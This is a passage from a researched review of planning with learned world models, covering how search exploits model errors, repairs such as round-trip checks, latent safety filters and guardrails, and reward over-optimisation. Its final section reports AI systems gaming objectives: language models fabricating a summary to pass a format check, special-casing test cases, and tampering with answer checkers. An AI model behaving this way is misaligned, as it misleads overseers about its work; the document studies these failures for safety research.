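On all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a plan that failed with an earlier one that worked, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost, so the planner was not just moving among plans that the model rated equally. They also executed 50 candidates from a single round. In round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, this had dropped to 44%, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

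For each combination, they counted the problems that the plan solved after at least one of the rounds, then calculated the share of these that the final plan failed to solve.

| World model and task | Lost with CEM | Lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM, Reacher (moving a two-joint arm to a target) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 16% | 17% |
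| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 8% | not tested |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (another task with a door) | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze (moving a ball through a maze) | 0% | not tested |

Seven of the 13 combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common but not inevitable, and it can affect the same model badly on one task and not at all on another.

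Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller test on PushT. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates at one decision, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. In both cases where it succeeded with fewer updates but failed with more, the extra updates had lowered the predicted cost. But both cases came from the same scene, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

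### Why the model's own scores look normal

Tian and colleagues tried to identify the failing plans without executing them. They measured how often a randomly chosen failing plan scored as more suspicious than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 47% | 46% |
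| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Best score based on the actions | 63% | 56% |

The predicted cost fails to distinguish good plans from bad ones because the planner has already minimised it for both. The novelty scores fail for much the same reason. The search adjusts the actions until the predicted end state resembles the goal, which is an ordinary scene, so the predicted future looks normal even when the planned actions wouldn't produce it.

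Actions were a slightly better sign of failure on Wall, where failing plans often used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the range of that data cut the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%. It did not reduce the losses on Cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The planner's large actions on Wall came from exploiting a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position. Its error looked normal on validation data, the recordings held back from training to test it. When Tian and colleagues corrected the labels using the simulator and retrained the model, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%, and the losses fell from 52%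 to 5%.

The worst CEM result therefore came largely from a mistake that engineers could fix once they knew about it, so 52% should not be treated as typical of world models. But the usual test of prediction error did not reveal the mistake, and the losses on Cube and Reacher came from a different model and different data.

### Telling exploited errors from missed plans

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated search failures from scoring failures by using the planner's cost function to score a solution they already knew would work. They counted a search failure if the known solution scored better than every plan the planner had tried, and a scoring failure if any of those plans scored at least as well.

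On PushT, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM). On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The cost function worked well there when applied to real outcomes, rating a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time, but it did so only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions.

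Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. On PushT, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They classed 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures, which seems to conflict with what Tian and colleagues found there. Both findings can be right, because a planner can abandon a good plan for one the model scores too highly and also miss a route that the model would have scored higher still. A search failure in this sense does not show that the model scored every other plan correctly.

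### Repairs and their costs

Tian and colleagues' repair, the round-trip check, compares a plan's actions with the movement in its predicted states. They train a small network to look at two consecutive latent states and work out what movement led from one to the other. If the delivery robot's planned actions add up to 4 metres of travel but its predicted states show only 2, the plan gets a penalty:

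$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. These world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network estimates only the sum of those actions. It could not recover their order, since stepping left and then right ends in the same place as stepping right and then left.

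| World model, task and planner | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM with replanning | 70% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 67% | 52% |

The check takes little compute. The network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. On Wall, the check did better than an ensemble of five predictors, which reached 61%. Networks trained on the same wrong labels can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not much of a safeguard.

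The PushT result shows that the check can harm a planner that was already working. Before adding the check, engineers therefore have to execute the planner's plans on about 50 problems to find out whether it needs one. This is easy in a simulator but dangerous if a bad plan could hurt somebody. The check also didn't fully protect against a longer search. With 60 rounds, success fell to 65% on Wall but held up on Cube.

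Some errors would also pass the check, which catches plans whose actions don't fit their predicted movement. Suppose the delivery robot's model treats a glass door as open air. The planned actions add up to 2 metres forward, and the predicted states show the robot 2 metres further on, so there is no mismatch to penalise, even though the door would block the robot.

Another approach is to train the model on the planner's own mistakes. In December 2025, Agrawal and colleagues proposed running a gradient planner, executing its plans in a simulator, and adding the simulated outcomes to the training data. In their current results, which include replanning, this raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but made no difference on PushT or Wall. The gap between predicted and simulated outcomes did not shrink, which suggests that missing data may not be its main cause. The method also needs a simulator,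 which engineers don't have for most real settings.

LeCun expects failed predictions to improve the world model, but these results suggest that adding the failures to the training data isn't always enough. Doing so may still help other planners. An earlier version of the paper reports that the same training helped CEM slightly when it replanned, from 90% to 96% on PointMaze and from 82% to 90% on Wall.

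Agrawal and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. They look for small changes to the recorded states and actions that most increase the model's prediction error, then train the model to predict the original outcome despite them. With the gradient planner, the success rate rose from 76% to 92% on PushT and from 80% to 96% on Wall. The method needs no simulator, but it doubles one of the main computations in training, and changes that are too large make the model worse. Agrawal and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

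Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan without improving the model. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an adaptive method that replans sooner where small movements have large effects, such as near the hinge of a door. When they added noise to a simulator, the method replanned more often and succeeded as often as replanning at every step. But noisy or blurred images triggered unnecessary replanning and reduced the savings in computation.

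Replanning does not change how the planner chooses among plans, so it can respond to an exploited error only after the robot has started to act on it. That is often good enough in a simulator, where a failed plan may do no lasting damage. On Wall, for example, a second plan brought CEM's success rate to 88%, almost the same as with the round-trip check. But a delivery robot that drives into a glass door its model missed may be unable to try a second plan. Benchmarks that report only success with replanning also don't show how often a single search produces a plan that fails.

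Robots sometimes do better when the world model isn't used to choose their actions. For each new Metaworld task, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded demonstrations with similar start and end positions. Using the model to choose among them solved at most 87 of 168 tasks, while averaging their actions solved 127. But averaging requires the robot hand's goal position and many demonstrations of similar tasks. It also failed badly on Wall, where it blended routes that passed through the door at different times.

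### A fault of prediction or of specification?

Someone who trusts written objectives can reasonably say that these are not specification failures. On Metaworld, the cost function rated real outcomes well, and on Wall, correcting the labels more than doubled the success rate without changing the cost function. Yu argues for separating these cases from those in which designers left out a safety objective, so that nobody blames the world model for the omission. Engineers can also use the distinction to decide what to fix, since rewriting a correct cost function would waste their time and might introduce a loophole.

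But the guardrail check that LeCun relies on applies only to predicted states. In Boney and colleagues' reactor, the real pressure exceeded the limit even though the limit was correct.

A model that is nearly always right may not be enough either. Suppose the delivery robot considers 300 shortcuts, each of which would hit somebody, and the model correctly predicts the contact 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, three of the shortcuts will look safe on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The shortcuts are faster than the safe route, so the planner will take one if it looks safe. A hard constraint would not help, since it would rule out only the shortcuts whose contacts the model predicted. Shared errors would change the 95%, but the search would still favour shortcuts whose contacts the model missed.

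Both readings are therefore correct. The failure lies in the prediction, and a correctly written guardrail still doesn't prevent it. Anyone who claims that a planner is safe because people can read its guardrails also needs evidence about the model's errors on the plans the search selects.

The repairs also make the cost function harder to interpret. Boney and colleagues' familiarity penalty and the round-trip check both add terms that don't describe what people want from the robot. Engineers add them to compensate for a particular model's errors, much as Jain and colleagues changed a driving cost to compensate for a short horizon. A reviewer would have to know the model's weaknesses to judge whether the weights on these terms are right.

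### Would better models remove the effect?

There is a mathematical reason for optimism. Jia and colleagues compare the plan that looks best with the plan that really is best among those the planner tried. If prediction errors are independent of the true costs and the planner chooses from a fixed set of $N$ plans, the chosen plan's true cost is higher on average by at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

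where $\sigma$ measures the size of the errors. The bound grows very slowly with search. To double it, a planner that tries 300 plans would have to try about 8 billion, and halving the model's errors would cancel even that increase. However, CEM and gradient search don't choose from a fixed set. They use the model's scores to decide what to try next, so they may find large errors much sooner than the formula suggests.

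The experiments mostly indicate that better predictions help. Correcting the Wall labels nearly eliminated the losses there. Jia and colleagues also deliberately made DINO-WM worse by storing its predictor's numbers at lower precision. On PushT, the share of failures that came from overrated plans rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

A lower average error is not a reliable sign of improvement, though. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal statistics of LeWM for TwoRoom, its validation error fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that CEM lost rose from 7% to 10%. The rise is small and may not mean much. Still, validation error measures how well a model predicts recorded behaviour, and a planner may choose actions that are not in the recordings.

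Even perfect predictions would not make every plan succeed. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a test on TwoRoom in which replacing the learned model with an exact predictor slightly lowered the success rate. The fault was in the quantity the planner minimized, which was the distance in latent space to a goal image. On the way to some goals, the true distance rises before it falls, so the planner stopped short. With the learned model, the planner solved 11 of the 16 problems it had failed with the exact predictor, possibly because the model's errors understated the distance to the goal after moving forward.

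The benefit of a better cost function can depend on how accurate the model's predictions are. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), replacing that distance with a learned cost raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%. On another model, whose prediction error was about 3.5 times as large, the learned cost succeeded 34% of the time, while a simpler cost reached 70%.

To settle this, researchers could train a series of increasingly accurate models for the same tasks, keeping the cost function fixed and checking the labels. They would run CEM, MPPI and gradient search on each model, with a few hundred to many millions of candidates, and execute the plans found at each search size, as Tian and colleagues did. Planning with an exact simulator would control for faults in the cost function. If better models only delayed the drop in success until the search was larger, faster computers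 could bring the problem back. If success no longer fell even under the strongest search, better models would have removed the effect on those tasks.

The tests would also need to include rare hazards that the training data barely covers. A model can have a very low average error and still be wrong about almost every glass door, and a planner searching for the shortest route will lead the robot to one.

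## Can goals and guardrails be written for a learned representation?

So far, people can write physical guardrails for a latent planner only by training extra networks that relate its states to metres and degrees. This has worked in small tests with obstacles and joint angles. Most latent planners take their goal from a picture and their guardrails from a trained classifier, and a reviewer can't read either the way LeCun's argument requires.

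A classical planner for the delivery robot works with coordinates. If the robot is at $(x_R,y_R)$ and a person is at $(x_P,y_P)$, both in metres, "stay 1 metre away" is a one-line constraint:

$$\sqrt{(x_R-x_P)^2+(y_R-y_P)^2}\ \ge\ 1$$

A latent state has no labelled quantities to put into such a formula. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes LeWM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested for exploited errors. Its encoder turns each camera image into 192 numbers. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next 192 numbers and an even, bell-shaped spread of values. Rotating the whole space would not change the score, so two training runs could produce models that predict equally well but encode information in the numbers quite differently.

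The distance may still be recoverable. Maes and colleagues trained small networks called probes to read physical quantities from LeWM's latent states, and found meaningful physical structure there. But the reliability of a constraint on a probe's output is limited by the probe's accuracy.

### A picture as the goal

Instead of writing a goal, people usually give the planner an image of the result they want. The encoder turns the image into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner minimises

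$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan. Nobody has to design a reward for each task. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, tried this on six kinds of simulated task, including mazes, block pushing and rope handling. On the hardest tasks, DINO-WM improved on earlier models by 45% on average. LeWM's success rate on PushT was 18% higher than that of its closest predecessor. Meta trained V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of *V-JEPA 2* that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, on 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. It could then grasp and move objects in new surroundings, provided that people supplied the subgoals.

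Many of these tests use nearby goals. Zhou and colleagues, for example, chose PushT goals that the robot could reach within 25 steps. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, instead made planners complete tasks from start to finish.

| Task | DINO-WM | LeWM | Nath and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 25% | 17% | 84% |
| Cube (already in the gripper) | 69% | 29% | 92% |
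| Rope (shaping a rope with two arms) | 25% | 13% | 94% |
| PushT | 3% | 2% | 52% |

Nath and colleagues' planner also minimises the distance to a goal image, so the image alone can't explain the low figures for the other two. Much of the improvement came from a better world model. When they trained their model to predict only one step ahead, its success rate on Reacher fell from 84% to 25%.

In a parking simulator built for *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), goal images also worked best at short range. LeWM reached 97% to 100% of goals about a metre away, 30% to 33% at 2.4 metres, and 0% to 21% at 4 metres. The trajectories differed between the three distances, so distance may not be the only cause.

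Latent distance may also measure the wrong thing. Designers of these models have to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state because that makes prediction trivial. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three common ways to prevent it, and all three mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the latent space. With the goal 40 steps away, planning failed in 38% to 52% of trials on the cup task and 41% to 76% on a task with a cliff, and most failures were irreversible.

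Engineers can improve the distance. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, reshaped the latent space and got higher success rates than LeWM. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still omit physical information the planner needs. The problem shrank when the encoder was also trained on physical quantities, but someone had to choose those quantities.

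Even a perfect distance would leave much unspecified. Suppose the delivery robot's goal image shows it outside room 12, with soup on its tray, an empty corridor and sunlight on the floor. The image doesn't show whether the sunlight matters or how hot the soup is allowed to be. The cost also applies only to the end of the plan, so the robot could knock somebody over on the way without penalty, as long as that person was out of view at the end. A person standing in the corridor would make the final image less like the goal, so the planner could lower the cost by driving them away. A written cost can have similar gaps, but a reader can list its terms.

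### A classifier as the guardrail

Some hazards, such as a spill, are hard to describe even with coordinates. For these, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed a latent safety filter, which checks each action that a planner or person proposes. Engineers build one in four steps:

1. They record the robot at work and label each moment as safe or failed.
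2. They train a world model on the recordings, then a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
3. They run reinforcement learning inside the world model to find out which states the robot can still save. This produces a value function $V$ and a fallback policy.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If $V$ is above a threshold there, the robot carries out the action. If not, the fallback policy takes over.

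Apart from a discount factor that helps training, the value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a staircase at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. The classifier gives +1 on the landing and −1 on the stairs. At 3 metres from the edge, braking keeps the robot on the landing, so $V$ is +1. At 1.5 metres, the classifier still gives +1, but every action leads to the stairs, so $V$ is −1. The filter therefore has to brake before the robot gets that close.

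These filters can work almost as well as conventional ones when the images show the danger. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car starting from 250 positions where it could still avoid an obstacle. A filter that used the car's true coordinates kept it safe in 96% of runs, and a latent filter that used images did so in 91%.

People still choose the labels and the threshold, but the encoder, world model, classifier, value function and fallback policy are all learned. Because the guardrail is now learned too, it is open to Byrnes's objection that a planner can satisfy a learned detector without doing what people want.

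### Dangers that the latent state omits

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with a colour camera and a thermal camera, but left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone. The colour-only filter often intervened in time, but its fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

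Ordinary accuracy partly hid the problem because few of the moments were unsafe. A simple classifier that used only the colour images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally. With both cameras, accuracy on that equal weighting was 99%.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy found a remedy that needs the thermal camera only during training. They trained the world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour ones, and the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. It intervened earlier than the filter that used both cameras, and at more variable temperatures. The remedy also required someone to recognise beforehand that temperature mattered.

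In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera clearly showed a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only this camera predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, it made this mistake only once.

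Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then used conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from held-out examples, to limit missed spills to about 12%. After this calibration, both versions of the filter let 14% of full bottles spill. But calibration made up for the camera-only version's lack of touch data by blocking any movement with a predicted risk above 2%. That version therefore allowed only 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the version with the touch sensor.

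### Dangers missing from the training data

A filter can also miss a visible danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the next image it generated showed the car somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the drive.

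As a remedy, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. They also prove a bound for their disagreement threshold, but it limits false alarms on familiar movements rather than missed failures.

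The networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score barely changed, and the car crashed. Their method compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. If the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. This avoided the crash, but it can respond only to errors that appear before the damage is done. They state that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

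### How much caution the latent state forces

If the encoder gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, no filter using that state can tell them apart. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter must block for this reason. They group recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and its outcome, into cells with similar latent states and actions. Their overlap measure is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

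Suppose a recording contains 100 safe transitions, and 40 of them share a cell with an unsafe one. To refuse every unsafe transition in the recording, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse those 40. It can accept the other 60, so the overlap of 40% is the minimum share of safe transitions it must refuse.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block to a goal. The block can be in different places and is visible in the camera images. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

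| How the designers used the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| To train the world model itself, along with its usual objective | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder for the filter | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap implied because they used trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%.

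Mootz and colleagues tested whether each latent state recorded the block by making 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the finished world model never distinguished the two scenes. The world model's encoder had received images of the block and discarded them. The filter with its own encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

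LeCun's architecture resembles the first design, since its cost module scores the states that the world model predicts. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they suggest giving the guardrails their own encoder. The separate encoder works from the current observation and the next action, but LeCun wants guardrails to check every predicted step of a long plan. That would require a model that also predicts the safety encoder's states.

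A filter can meet its calibration guarantee and still have a gap like this one. The filter on the finished world model accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those the block caused. A delivery robot's filter could accept a similarly small share of hazards overall and still miss most hazards to someone lying on the floor, if such cases were rare in the calibration data.

### Bringing back metres and degrees

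JEPA-Shield translates latent predictions into physical units so that a program can check them against written rules, for example that the vehicle must not touch an obstacle or that a trailer must not jackknife. It leaves LeWM unchanged and adds two networks. One converts the predicted latent states into positions and headings, and the other turns the current camera image into a map of unsafe areas.

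The translation has errors, so the planner needs a safety margin. Suppose engineers record 99 test drives of the delivery robot and note the largest position error in each. If the 95th smallest of these is 0.3 metres, conformal prediction guarantees with at least 95% probability that the largest error on the next drive will be at most 0.3 metres. "Stay 1 metre away" then becomes "keep a predicted distance of at least 1.3 metres". The guarantee requires the next drive to be exchangeable with the test drives, which roughly means coming from the same mix of situations and actions.

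JEPA-Shield calibrates its margins on 1,000 recorded trajectories. It keeps as much of each plan as possible while ensuring the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues tested it on 96 parking problems in each of three settings.

| Planner | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with a penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
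| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full system had no collisions or other violations in 288 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Without the shield, 34% of tractor runs were unsafe. The planner with a clearance penalty was unsafe in 42% of tractor runs, so a soft guardrail on a learned safety score worked much worse than checking physical limits with a margin.

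Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that a returned plan satisfies the limits with 95% probability, provided that the planner starts with a valid plan for stopping, the obstacles stay still, and the rule check never understates a danger. The margin covers errors in predicted motion but not in the map of unsafe areas. The proof applies at intervals of 0.2 seconds and only if the vehicle follows the plan without replanning, but the real system replans constantly.

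The exchangeability assumption is the hardest to defend. The calibration trajectories came from recorded driving, but the planner chooses from about 1,000 to 4,000 candidate plans. A search can favour plans with unusually large errors, as happened in the tests by Tian and colleagues. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover every candidate at once and that the chosen plan must meet the assumption.

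Nath and colleagues leave the constraint in latent space. They use a simulator to label images by whether they obey a written rule, such as keeping the gripper below 9 centimetres, and train a classifier on those labels. The planner then calculates a tube, meaning the range of latent states that the robot might reach given the model's errors, and keeps the whole tube within the region the classifier marks as safe.

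The robot stayed within the height limit in 94% of runs on the cube task, compared with 25% to 31% when the planner applied the limit without allowing for model errors. On the task with a rope and an obstacle, it was safe in all 35 runs, compared with 37% of runs with the earlier kind of latent safety filter.

Their theorem guarantees that the latent state stays inside the tube with a chosen probability. It assumes that the errors at every step are exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the calculated error ranges cover the real ones, and that the controller can handle every error within those ranges. The classifier has its own calibration, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee the gripper's height. Long plans also need a lot of calibration data. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, the method allows a 0.1% chance of error at each step, which requires at least 999 examples.

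AnySafe lets a user specify a constraint with an image. In one test, a robot had to sweep sweets across a table while keeping them out of one area, which was specified by an image of sweets there. AnySafe's filter measures how similar the current latent state is to the forbidden one. In the car simulation, a filter based on raw latent similarity classed 48% of unsafe states as safe. That fell to 8% after Agrawal, Seo and colleagues trained an extra network on labelled positions. Because the network was trained on positions, the image constrains where things are, not their colour or temperature.

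AnySafe guarantees only that it will detect states similar to the forbidden one at a chosen rate, assuming the calibration pairs represent those the robot will encounter. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the value function that determines when to intervene. The method is also limited to constraint images from the world model's training data.

### From obstacles to people

In principle, these methods could enforce the rule "Do not hit people." Engineers can label where people are, decode their positions and add a margin. They would first have to remove JEPA-Shield's assumption that obstacles stay still. People's movements are also harder to calibrate for than a car's, partly because people react to the robot.

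"Do not harm people" is harder to learn from recordings, because some harms depend on facts that no camera shows and others appear only after the recording ends. The delivery robot could scald somebody with soup, block a fire exit or frighten a patient into falling. Filters also need examples of failure. Seo and colleagues could get theirs by collapsing a tower of blocks 90 times, but researchers can't injure people to get examples. Simulated injuries would help only if the simulator represented the causes of injury correctly.

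Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because it needs correct labels to measure errors against. A filter could detect 98% of the events its designers labelled as harm and still miss every kind of harm they left out. Engineers can instead write rules for measurable causes of harm, such as contact force, speed near people and the temperature of the load, and train networks to decode each one. If the decoding worked, a latent planner would be about as controllable as a classical one, but Russell's objection about omitted variables would still apply.

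A convincing demonstration would use a physical robot among moving, instrumented dummies, with rules that its engineers wrote in physical units. Force sensors and a separate tracking system would measure violations, so the result would not depend on the robot's own model. The engineers would keep the rules and margins unchanged while they let the planner search for longer and added unfamiliar objects. They would count violations in the plans it chose and report rare cases separately, such as a dummy lying on the floor. Because a robot that never moved would break no rules, the robot would also have to finish most of its deliveries.

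The robot would have to complete about 30,000 trips without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that it breaks a rule on fewer than one trip in 10,000. That would establish only that it obeys the rules. To find out whether the rules cover harm, people who had not read them would have to watch the recordings and mark everything they considered dangerous. If they kept finding harms that broke no rule, the specification would have failed even though the decoding worked.

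## Are written costs safer than learned rewards?

Written costs are easier to diagnose and repair than learned rewards, but nobody has shown that AI systems exploit them less often. Trained agents and language models have found loopholes in both. For planners, researchers have measured how more intensive search exploits a learned reward, but they have not run the same test on a written cost that contains ordinary engineering mistakes.

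### How optimisers exploit learned rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards to people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. With about an hour of human time, they could train complex behaviours without writing a reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot trained this way that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, its hand hovered between the camera and the object, and the person judging the clips mistook this for a grasp. The reward model had learned what looked good to the evaluator, so fitting it more closely to the same judgements would not have helped.

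Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such errors grow with optimisation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward, as judged by the large model, followed

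$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true reward rises until $d$ reaches $\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. At $\alpha/\beta$ all the benefit has gone. The distance grows slowly, from about 2.4 with 1,000 answers to 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

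More human judgements raise the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true reward reached at any level of selection grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

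### Written rewards in trained systems

Agents have found loopholes in written rewards just as easily. A simulated robot arm had to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

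Anyone could have read these two objectives, and they are enough to explain the behaviour. But OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. A planner would not have made the boat's objective safer, because circling scores more than finishing. With an accurate model and a long enough horizon, a planner would circle too.

Developers now train language models on mathematics and coding problems where a program checks the answer. The program is a written objective, and models exploit it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete several tasks described in text files, but one file was empty. The grading program checked only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read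 the program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

Every leading model tested gamed the objective at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the rate was 32% to 170% higher afterwards. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to newer ones. Some of the models were also trained against learned rewards, so written tests may not account for the whole increase.

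Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code for particular test cases instead of solving the problem, at least partly because training had rewarded this.

These results can't be combined into a rate at which machines exploit written objectives. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling exploits of learned rewards, visible tests and the software around a task, because the mechanisms differ. In Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez's *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, a model could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that tested its answer. Most planners cannot alter the code that computes their cost, so that kind of exploit provides little evidence about them.

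Some objectives that look written also depend on a learned model. Developers may write a list of criteria in ordinary language and have a language model score each answer against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as the sum of true quality, the scoring model's biases (such as giving longer answers higher scores), and noise. Training can then raise the score by increasing the bias term instead of quality. LeCun's cost term for joy in nearby humans would have the same weakness.

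### Written and learned checks on the same task

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the fairest comparison in language models in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained the same model with the same algorithm on mathematics problems and changed only the check on its answers. One check used hand-written rules to decide whether an answer matched the known solution. Others added a language model to reconsider answers the rules had rejected.

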